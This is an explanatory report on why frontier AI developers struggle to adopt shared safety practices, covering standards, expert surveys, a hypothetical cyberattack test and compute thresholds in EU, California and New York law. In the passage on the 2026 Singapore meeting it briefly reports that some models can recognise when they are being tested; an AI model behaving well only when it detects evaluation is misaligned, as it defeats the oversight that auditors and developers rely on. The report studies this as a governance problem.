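# Obstacles to Shared Safety Practices for Advanced AI Development

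## What a shared safety practice is and how one comes about

In the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a shared safety practice is a precaution that several companies take in the same way, whether or not a law requires it. Testing a new system for dangerous abilities before release and letting an outside body examine it could both become shared practices. Most of the leading companies already do something similar, but their methods and criteria differ, so outsiders often struggle to tell whether one company was as careful as its competitor.

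The systems in question are general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots that write essays and computer code are a familiar example. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier AI, and the organisations that train them are called frontier developers, or developers for short. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai train models at or near the same level. Some developers say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

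Any definition of a frontier model has to account for the fact that models keep improving. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A model that ranks fifth today can still qualify if it beats last year's leader. The Forum, an industry body, deliberately made the definition broad to include more companies that could contribute to its work.

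### Practice, standard and law

A company's own practice is whatever that company decides to do. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, it commissioned the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, to look for risky behaviour such as persuasion and long-range planning. OpenAI was free to choose other testers or other questions the next time. A practice becomes shared when several developers carry it out in the same way, and getting them to do it in the same way is the hard part. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all used red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. But if one company's red team works for two days and another's works for two months, the companies are hardly following the same practice.

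A standard is a written specification that a recognised body has adopted and against which someone can check a company's conduct. A law obliges the company to act, usually with a penalty if it does not. Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a law can give legal effect to doing so. The European Union does this through harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a product that complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's *Official Journal* has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities must assume it satisfies the matching legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show for itself that it meets the requirements.

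### From experiment to law

Schuett and colleagues offer a simple model of how a precaution travels from one company's habits into legislation:

1. Different companies experiment with different governance mechanisms.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. The best practices inform the work of standard-setting bodies.
4. Standards become law.

In the first step, one developer might hire outside testers for a safety test while another builds its own team. After a few years of comparing results, people in the field would learn which arrangement finds more problems. A standards body would then write that arrangement down, and a legislature would eventually make it compulsory. The model appears in a paper that mainly reports a survey of 51 specialists. The survey was meant to help with the second step by finding out which practices already had broad support, and nearly all of them did, at least when worded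 abstractly.

The paper cautions that the steps often run in parallel in practice. Europe has even run some of them in reverse order. The Commission asked the standards bodies for specifications in ten areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight, while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The Act then became law before any of the specifications were ready. The first result, described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), is a standard for quality management, meaning the internal procedures an AI provider uses to keep its work in line with the legal requirements. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October, after a Commission decision. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023, but the Commission judged that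 its goals and definitions did not match the Act's requirements and asked for a new one. A company that had adopted the international standard early could not simply present it as proof of compliance.

The harmonised standards now in preparation cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is used for, such as screening job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Commission has instead endorsed a code of practice, which is voluntary and helps developers meet their duties under the Act but does not bring the presumption of conformity. Frontier developers therefore have legal duties in Europe but no harmonised standard yet for how to fulfil them.

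In the United States, by contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the approach to standards as "private sector-led", and its own guidance on AI is voluntary. Early in 2026 it sought comments on a draft about benchmark tests, in which a computer program gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opens by stating that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge". By that account the second step had barely started, yet Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a few jurisdictions were already turning some practices into legal requirements.

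Running the steps in parallel can go wrong in two ways. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The four-step model offers little help with this choice because its second step, in which best practices "emerge", leaves out who has to compare the practices, decide what counts as better and persuade the others.

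### Who does the writing

Developers write the first version of almost every safety practice, as internal policies that they may or may not publish. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, promised technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to support industry best practices. Member companies fund the Forum and sit on its board, so it has access to what they know but also depends on them. It concentrates on threats to public safety from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that technology executives also signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation at the White House at the end of September 2026.

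Formal international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC), which have a joint subcommittee for AI. European standards come from CEN, the committee for general standards, and CENELEC, the committee for electrotechnical standards. According to CEN-CENELEC, their joint AI committee, JTC 21, adopts suitable international standards and drafts its own where EU law needs them. Experts from industry, academia and civil society apply to take part through national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend and advise but do not draft. The work has run late, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced special measures to finish it by the end of 2026.

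NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, works on frontier models through a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and CAISI was renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate, which is to develop guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards and test models for risks to national security. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

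Other governments have similar institutes. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested models jointly with its American counterpart. According to NIST, an international network of these institutes has published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI. The institutes can write guidance and run tests, but legislatures and regulators decide whether to make a practice compulsory.

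### Frameworks, evaluations and audits

Three instruments come up in nearly every proposal for a shared practice. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy that says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a set of if-then commitments to add a certain protection or hold a model back if the model can do a certain thing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Each company writes its own, so frameworks are still individual company practices.

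The "if" half of the commitment depends on a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The test can be a benchmark, or it can measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can accomplish. One way to measure uplift is to set two groups of people the same task, give the model to only one group, and compare the results. The two kinds of test measure different things, since a model that fails to complete an attack alone may still greatly help someone who knows the first half of the job. Testers also have to choose which version of the model to examine. Developers train their products to refuse harmful requests, so a test of the finished product measures those refusals along with the underlying ability. For this reason, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's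 May 2026 statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

What should follow from a bad result is a separate question. Schuett and colleagues listed it as open in 2023, along with whether rival companies could coordinate a pause.

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a model or its developer and reports its findings. An audit of a developer covers its policies, its lines of responsibility and whether staff follow them. CAISI's testing comes close to an audit of models. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements are voluntary, and the announcement gave the number of evaluations but not their results. CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to obtain open-weight models, whose trained parameters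 anyone can download and run, and it has published assessments of several from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. With a closed model, the auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, unless a law requires more.

### A test for help with cyberattacks

One candidate for a shared practice is that every frontier developer tests each new model before release for its ability to help with serious cyberattacks, and holds the model back if it exceeds a set level. The threat is real. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in their operations. The idea is hardly controversial, since cyberattacks are among the few dangers that both the Frontier Model Forum and CAISI single out. Part of the groundwork is under way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until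 22 February 2027 on a first draft about measuring uplift (SI stands for super intelligence).

Suppose two developers adopt the practice as worded above. The first tests its model on forty hacking puzzles and will hold it back if it solves more than thirty. The second tests its model on a replica of a company's computer network and will hold it back only if it takes over the whole network without human help. The same model might solve thirty-five puzzles but get stuck halfway through the network. The first developer would have to hold it back and the second could sell it, yet both could truthfully say that they had tested for serious cyber risk and kept to their limit.

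To turn the sentence into a common practice, somebody has to take at least six steps:

1. **Decide what it covers.** "Every frontier developer" needs a boundary that a company can find itself inside or outside of, and "new model" has to settle whether an update to an old one counts.
2. **Show that it works.** A low score should mean that the model cannot give serious help, and not that the testers gave up too soon. There should also be some reason to think that holding a model back prevents attacks.
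3. **Write it down.** The text has to fix the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the level that triggers the hold, and it has to stay usable as models improve.
4. **Let competitors share what they know.** Developers will need one another's results and failures to agree on a good test, and some of that information is commercially valuable or useful to an attacker.
5. **Get rivals to adopt it.** A company that delays a model may lose customers to one that does not, perhaps in another country.
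6. **Check that they do it.** Someone outside the company must be able to find out whether it ran the test properly and respected the result.

The first three steps face obstacles to determining a practice, which make it hard to find out or agree on what the right practice is. Adoption and checking face obstacles to spreading it, which keep developers from taking up a practice once it is known. Sharing information belongs to both groups, because developers need the information to design the test and later to learn from its failures. The two kinds of obstacle need different remedies. With more research, developers may learn where to set the level for a cyber test, but a company will not give up a profitable release because of research alone.

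## What experts have named as the obstacles

The distinction between determining a practice and spreading it comes from a participant in an online workshop in May 2023. Schuett and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, held the workshop alongside their survey of 51 specialists, and their notes from it list eleven obstacles to common safety practices. The survey did not ask about obstacles, but its results show where support for a practice starts to weaken, which is a reasonable place to start looking for them.

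### Fifty statements, 51 answers

The researchers invited 92 people from developers, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 30 compulsory statements and up to 20 optional ones about what companies trying to build AGI should do. The scale ran from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with a separate "I don't know" option. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly fifteen seconds a statement.

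Agreement was high on almost every statement. The mean over all 50 statements was 1.39, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Each of the top five practices was supported by 98% of respondents: risk assessment before deployment, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party audits of models, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming. The same share supported monitoring models after release and checking research for potential harm before publishing it, but the means for these two were slightly lower.

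A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. The exception was that developers should notify one another before they deploy a powerful model. Only 13.2% opposed this, but 28.9% neither agreed nor disagreed and 15.8% did not know, which leaves about 42% in favour. It had the lowest mean of all, and the next four were not far above it:

| What developers should do | All | Developers' staff | Academia | Civil society |
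|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other developers before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Avoid deploying a model much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 (all non-developers) | 0.4 (all non-developers) |
| Let researchers from other developers examine a model before deployment | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm before deploying it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
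| Notify a suitable government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Four of these practices would have a developer tell or show outsiders something before a release, and the one on capability jumps would have it hold back its best product. Respondents apparently hesitated over advance notice of a product, but they were quite willing to let rivals share information about dangers. Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other developers scored 1.7. Sharing information about security threats scored 1.5, and nobody disagreed with it.

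Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. They suggest that respondents may have thought it unrealistic for competitors to notify one another. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day, which might mean that developers already notify one another, though this is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge.

Staff of the developers were the most in favor of the practices overall, with a mean of 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. The gaps between the developers' staff and each of the other groups were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but the gap between academia and civil society was not. However, the test pooled every rating, so it treated one person's forty or so answers as if they came from forty different people, which makes differences look more certain than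 they are.

The sectors did not differ significantly on any single statement. In the table, developers' staff appear to prefer having a rival inspect their model to telling a government about it. They were also less supportive than everyone else of pausing development when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). But the comparisons included 25 respondents from developers and 13 from each of the other groups, and fewer people answered the optional statements, so even a gap as wide as 1.2 against 0.2 could be noise.

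### Eleven obstacles from a one-hour workshop

The workshop took place on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open. Schuett and colleagues invited the same 92 people, and 21 of them came. The seven researchers moderated and took notes under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The group spent an hour discussing the obstacles to creating best practices, what research could remove them, and how to do that research.

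The table lists every obstacle in the notes. The right-hand column applies each one to the example of a common test for help with cyberattacks.

| Obstacle | Kind | What it could mean for a shared cyberattack test |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of suitable evaluation criteria, for instance for audits or dangerous-capability evaluations | Determining | Testers cannot tell which score is too high |
| Lack of agreed definitions, for instance of "AGI" and "general-purpose AI" | Determining | Companies disagree about which models need the test |
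| The field changes rapidly | Determining | New models soon solve every task in the test |
| Improving a practice by trial and error takes time | Determining | Testers find out what they missed only after several releases |
| Different views on when AGI will arrive | Determining | Some call the test urgent and others call it premature |
| Many existing initiatives do not address the specific problems of companies building AGI | Determining | A general standard for risk management offers no cyber test to copy |
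| Various uncertainties, for instance about AI's impact on the economy and national security | Determining | It is unclear how much harm a delayed release would prevent |
| Collective action problems | Spreading | A company accepts the delay only if its rivals do |
| Incentives to race | Spreading | A company fears that a less responsible one will get there first |
| Antitrust concerns | Spreading | Rivals worry that agreeing to hold models back breaks competition law |
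| Liability concerns | Spreading | A recorded bad result could become evidence in a lawsuit |

Schuett and colleagues list seven obstacles to determining practices and four to spreading them, but these counts don't show that finding out what to do is the bigger problem. The obstacles are examples that participants suggested, with no ranking or vote, so a worry that everyone shared looks the same as one that a single person mentioned. The counts also depend on how finely someone divides the subject. "The field changes rapidly" and "improving a practice takes time" are two halves of one difficulty, since slow improvement would matter much less if models weren't changing. And because of the Chatham House Rule, readers can't tell whether the antitrust worry came from a company employee who had run into it or from an academic who thought it plausible.

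Part of the list is also out of date. In May 2023, hardly any initiative dealt specifically with frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum and government institutes now do, so the complaint that existing initiatives have the wrong focus is much weaker. The other obstacles remain, to varying degrees.

Asked what research would help, participants came up with six questions:

- How can existing work, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, be adapted to AGI?
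- How could a test prove that a system is not aligned, meaning that it does not act as its makers intend?
- Where should thresholds lie, for instance for the computation used in training, and how should they change over time?
- How can outsiders examine a model without exposing sensitive information?
- How can a developer monitor the use of its systems and still respect users' privacy?
- What does a robust system of audits need, and what can other industries teach about it?

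Almost all of these concern what a good practice would look like. The proposals for making progress were more evenly spread:

- **Enforcement.** A third party could audit developers for compliance with the practices and voice concerns more freely than the companies' own staff.
- **Wider participation.** Whoever creates the practices should draw on the views of different stakeholders.
- **Outside pressure.** Binding regulation or greater public awareness could push developers to improve.
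- **A survey of existing practices.** Researchers could document what each developer does now and look for gaps.
- **An ideal system card.** A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its risks. A model version of one would give companies something to aim for.

Enforcement and outside pressure directly address the collective action problem, because a company has less to lose by complying when it knows its rivals must comply too. Documenting existing practices and designing an ideal system card would help with evaluation criteria. None of the proposals deals with antitrust or liability, which are legal problems that better tests and more audits would not solve. An auditor's report could even make the liability problem worse by putting more unfavorable findings in writing.

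### How far to trust the survey

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They chose the experts partly by their own judgement and probably favoured people they knew. Experts who cared most about the subject may have been the most likely to respond. The sample leaned towards specialists in AGI safety and governance and included few safety engineers or people from aviation and nuclear power. The statements also did not specify when a developer should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of next year and others of the period just before AGI.

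The list of respondents adds to the doubts about the sample. Of the 33 people who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. The 18 who stayed anonymous may have made the sample more balanced, but the group described as "developers' staff" could consist largely of Google DeepMind employees.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, obtained two reviews of the survey, and both reviewers rated the paper highly (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The reviewer in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) nevertheless saw a risk that safety-minded people were over-represented, and questioned how much abstract agreement reveals about what companies would do in practice. It is unclear, for example, whether respondents would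 still favour red teaming and outside audits if these delayed a product for months. The other reviewer found the choice of statements circular because the researchers had taken some of them from what developers were already doing or planning, so developers' staff were likely to approve. This reviewer also could not see how the results supported the conclusion that developers need to improve their risk management, since respondents had rated what companies should do, not how well they were doing it.

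These criticisms weaken the claim of consensus more than they weaken the list of obstacles. A list of examples can be useful without a representative sample, and a safety-minded insider may know well what is delaying a practice. But the bias probably affected which obstacles the experts named. People who already believe in a practice tend to explain its absence by competition, lawyers or a lack of research. A sceptic might have said that the practice is not worth the trouble, which no obstacle on the list quite captures.

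Many experts are sceptical about catastrophic risks from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with professional or graduate experience of machine learning, about two thirds of them academic researchers. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, mean agreement that AGI is too far away was 1.86 among safety researchers and 3.18 among academics. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

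Experts are divided over timelines. A simpler obstacle in Field's data is that many experts do not know the ideas behind the safety practices. About 58% had never heard of "scalable oversight" or knew only the name. The term means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. The least worried respondents tended to be the least familiar with such concepts, though nobody can tell from a single survey which causes the other. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people invited took part, and none of the questions concerned specific company practices. The survey also illustrates the problem of definitions, because it described AGI as AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science and engineering, a much higher bar than the one in the 2023 survey.

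### Later evidence on finding the right practice

Later studies provide evidence of several of the obstacles to determining a practice, particularly the lack of evaluation criteria. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) is based on interviews with five people who develop safety benchmarks in universities and companies. They said it is hard to get human raters to agree on whether an answer is unsafe, and that there is no clear way to make sure a benchmark score reflects how a system behaves once people are using it. A company that adopts a benchmark as its criterion faces both problems. Five interviews cannot establish how common these doubts are, but benchmark developers would normally have the most reason to defend benchmarks.

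The best evidence on the speed of the field comes from a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds and usually let them revise their answers after seeing what others said. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a variant called a Policy Delphi, which aims to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. They invited 203 experts in European AI policy in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve of them answered both, so 29 people took part in all. The panel was mainly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and non-profits. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second.

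In this panel, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. This concern is about legislation, unlike the workshop's similar complaint about a rapidly changing field. A company can change a test faster than a parliament can change a law, so a practice that would fail as a law might still work as an industry standard. One panellist disputed the premise, arguing that laws set out the values that new technologies must adapt to, and that laws that don't refer to a particular technology need not fall behind.

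Support also weakens when a practice becomes a hard limit. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 about AI that can do AI research. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet the group was split on whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. Almost all favoured measures for greater transparency.

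In 2023, by contrast, the statement that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored 1.6. The two groups answered different questions, so the difference does not prove that anyone changed their mind. Unlike a red line, "sufficiently dangerous" lets each respondent imagine a threshold that suits them. The Unjournal's first reviewer had suspected a similar problem with the survey's abstract wording.

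### Later evidence on getting practices adopted

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) comes close to separating the two kinds of obstacle, although that was not its purpose. The study asked 76 experts to judge 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, and 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be.

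The survey cannot explain why some developers don't use measures that almost all the experts consider feasible and most think would work. The experts answered on the assumption that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators supervised them. Those assumptions remove nearly every obstacle to adoption, so the results are best read as expert opinion on a world in which the adoption problem has already been solved. Only 7.9% of the sample, about six people, came from industry, so few of those judging feasibility would have had to carry out the measures. Judging a measure feasible also doesn't settle its details. For example, an expert can be sure that outside audits are possible without knowing what the auditor should measure.

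In the largest of the recent studies, experts placed "competitive dynamics", the danger that a race leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, asking them to rate the risks over the following five years. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of catastrophic results, such as more than a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars in losses, if organisations carried on as before. With pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate fell to about 7%. For most risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

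Saeri and colleagues interpret this pattern as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself while society gets the benefit. The interpretation is plausible, and some of the experts mentioned race pressures in their comments. But the panel rated how much harm a race could do, not whether racing keeps any particular practice from spreading or whether it is a bigger obstacle than, say, antitrust law. The study therefore supports the view that competition is dangerous, but it does not show how far competition explains the patchy adoption of practices such as outside audits.

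The European panel was blunter about voluntary measures. Four fifths of those who answered rejected the idea that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. One of them complained that developers in the UK had broken a commitment to give early access for testing. The panel ranked enforcement resources for the authorities first among ways to keep European rules up to date, and 12 of the 18 people who answered that question (67%) called them very important. Cooperation with industry on standards came fifth out of six. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that a panel with so few industry members may have more faith in formal regulation than others would. The small number of answers also makes the percentages fragile.

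The panel also judged some of the most desirable policies to be unlikely. Although 86% rated robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade as desirable or very desirable, only 28% rated it as likely or very likely. The 2023 survey recorded what respondents thought ought to happen, but not whether they expected it to.

An international meeting of scientists in Singapore in May 2026 produced perhaps the plainest statement that adoption is now the main obstacle. More than 100 participants from 13 countries, including staff of several frontier developers, contributed to a joint list of research priorities. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are held accountable. Their best example was AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In their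 view, the science of preventing it is comparatively mature, but prevention still lacks standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

The same group described AI auditing as an immature field and warned that some models can now recognise when they are being tested, which undermines the results. Which of the two kinds of obstacle matters more therefore depends on the danger. The main task with abusive images is to get companies to adopt known practices, whereas nobody yet knows the right practice for a model that behaves well only when it notices a test. The document came out of several rounds of comments on a draft, without a vote, and did not cover public policy. It gives a considered opinion that incentives are too weak, but does not measure how weak they are or establish which ones would work.

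### Obstacles missing from the 2023 list

Auditors have given some of the most specific accounts of the obstacles they face. *Audit Cards* (2025) interviewed people who design, run and report on AI evaluations or work on the related policy and standards. Two interviewees mentioned that developers give access to closed models voluntarily. Three described a tension between the time an audit needs and the commercial pressure to release quickly, and four said that guidance on how long an audit should take would help. The 2023 workshop had proposed third-party auditing as a remedy for competitive pressure, but these interviews suggest that auditors face the same pressure.

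*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar complaints from the wider literature. Outside evaluators have been short of money, capacity and information, and developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and demanded results at very short notice. Kalkar and colleagues belong to evaluation organisations and have an interest in better terms for evaluators, but their account agrees with what the interviewees described a year earlier. They also cite a 2026 survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones, whose respondents saw independent verification as useful mainly for high-risk uses or where existing oversight falls short.

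Other obstacles lie inside the companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews about five years of studies on how companies put responsible AI into practice. It finds that practitioners lack training, that support from their organisations is uneven, and that few of the available tools fit their daily work. A board may approve a safety test that an overworked team then has to run with a method nobody has taught it. The 2023 list leaves out this kind of problem because it treats a developer as a single actor that either adopts a practice or does not. The review covers industry in general, and the best-funded frontier developers may be better off than most, though money alone does not guarantee trained staff or a manager willing to delay a launch.

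Secrecy about unreleased models could also weaken practices that companies have formally adopted. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, many researchers expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use. The most common reason, given in 12 of the 25 interviews, was to preserve a competitive advantage. Another, given in 10, was that computing power is limited and a company might prefer to use it for its own research. These are predictions, and the opposing argument, that companies will release their models because they need revenue, also came up in 10 interviews. But if the prediction is right, a rule that applies "before deployment" to the public may never apply to the most capable models. In 2023, the statement that developers should treat internal use like external release had a mean agreement score of only 1.0.

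None of these later studies asked a new panel which of the eleven obstacles mattered most. Their geographical coverage is also limited. The workshop drew on the survey's invitees, and those who can be identified worked mostly at American and British institutions, while the Policy Delphi looked only at Europe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which methods against them are most promising. It expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but hopes the survey would uncover unexpected common ground.

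## Deciding which models and companies a practice covers

The cyberattack test is meant for "every frontier developer" and "each new model". Those terms must be clear enough for a company's lawyer to tell whether the test applies, ideally before the company pays for training. If the definition is vague, companies near the boundary will decide for themselves, and those most opposed to the test will find reasons to exempt themselves. If it is too broad, testers will spend their time on university models that can barely write a working program. An industry body that wrote the test would have to settle the same question about its own members.

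Existing standards offer little guidance on scope. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most of them address narrow AI, and that a key step in setting the scope is to state what a system is for. This is easy for a program that reads X-rays, but a chatbot has thousands of uses, including some its developer did not intend, such as breaking into a hospital's network. Ziosi and colleagues therefore want the scope to include foreseeable misuse, but they find that methods for anticipating it are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

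### Why the usual terms do not settle it

Two of the expert surveys use very different thresholds for "AGI", so a duty that began with AGI would have no agreed start date and might begin only after the harm it was meant to prevent. AI systems also gain abilities unevenly. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. A model could therefore be good at hacking long before it met either definition.

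The term "general-purpose AI" is too broad. New York law defines the closely related term "foundation model" by broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). A small model from several years ago can meet all three criteria. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 training operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

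Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on competing models, so a model can lose the label without changing. That may be good enough for deciding who can join an industry group, but a company planning a year of work needs a more stable definition.

### Boundaries in three laws

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models to cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

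| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10^25 operations (presumption) | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Company | No size test | Fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

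Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model above the training-compute threshold poses "systemic risk", a classification that brings the heaviest duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold as algorithms improve.

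New York's definition includes no comparable power to designate smaller models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's law on which models are covered, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says the revenue test also comes from California's law. Illinois has passed a similar law, which should take effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

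New York divides developers into two tiers by revenue. According to the bill text published by the New York State Senate, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it when deploying it and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. The clause on fines of up to $3 million mentions only large developers, so smaller developers face no matching fine for breaching their duties.

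If each jurisdiction used its own compute threshold to decide which models need the cyberattack test, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would need it in Europe but not in California or New York.

### How a compute threshold ages

Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. It also tracks a model's ability fairly well at any given time. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

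Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, and modelled the score C as

C = k log F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much the score gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about six. An ability that took 10^26 operations would then take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

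The value of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would leave the compute requirement unchanged, while a factor of 50 would lower it to 4 × 10^22 after two years, which is within reach of far more organisations. Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which they did not have the data to test.

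At the central rate, cutting a threshold to a tenth offsets about 15 months of progress. About that much time separates the signing of California's law in September 2025 from the date New York's takes effect, so the same threshold would correspond to considerably more capable models by the later date.

One could reply that leading developers also keep using more compute. Our World in Data estimates that the compute used for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. On that view, the newest models stay above the compute threshold even as older abilities become achievable below it.

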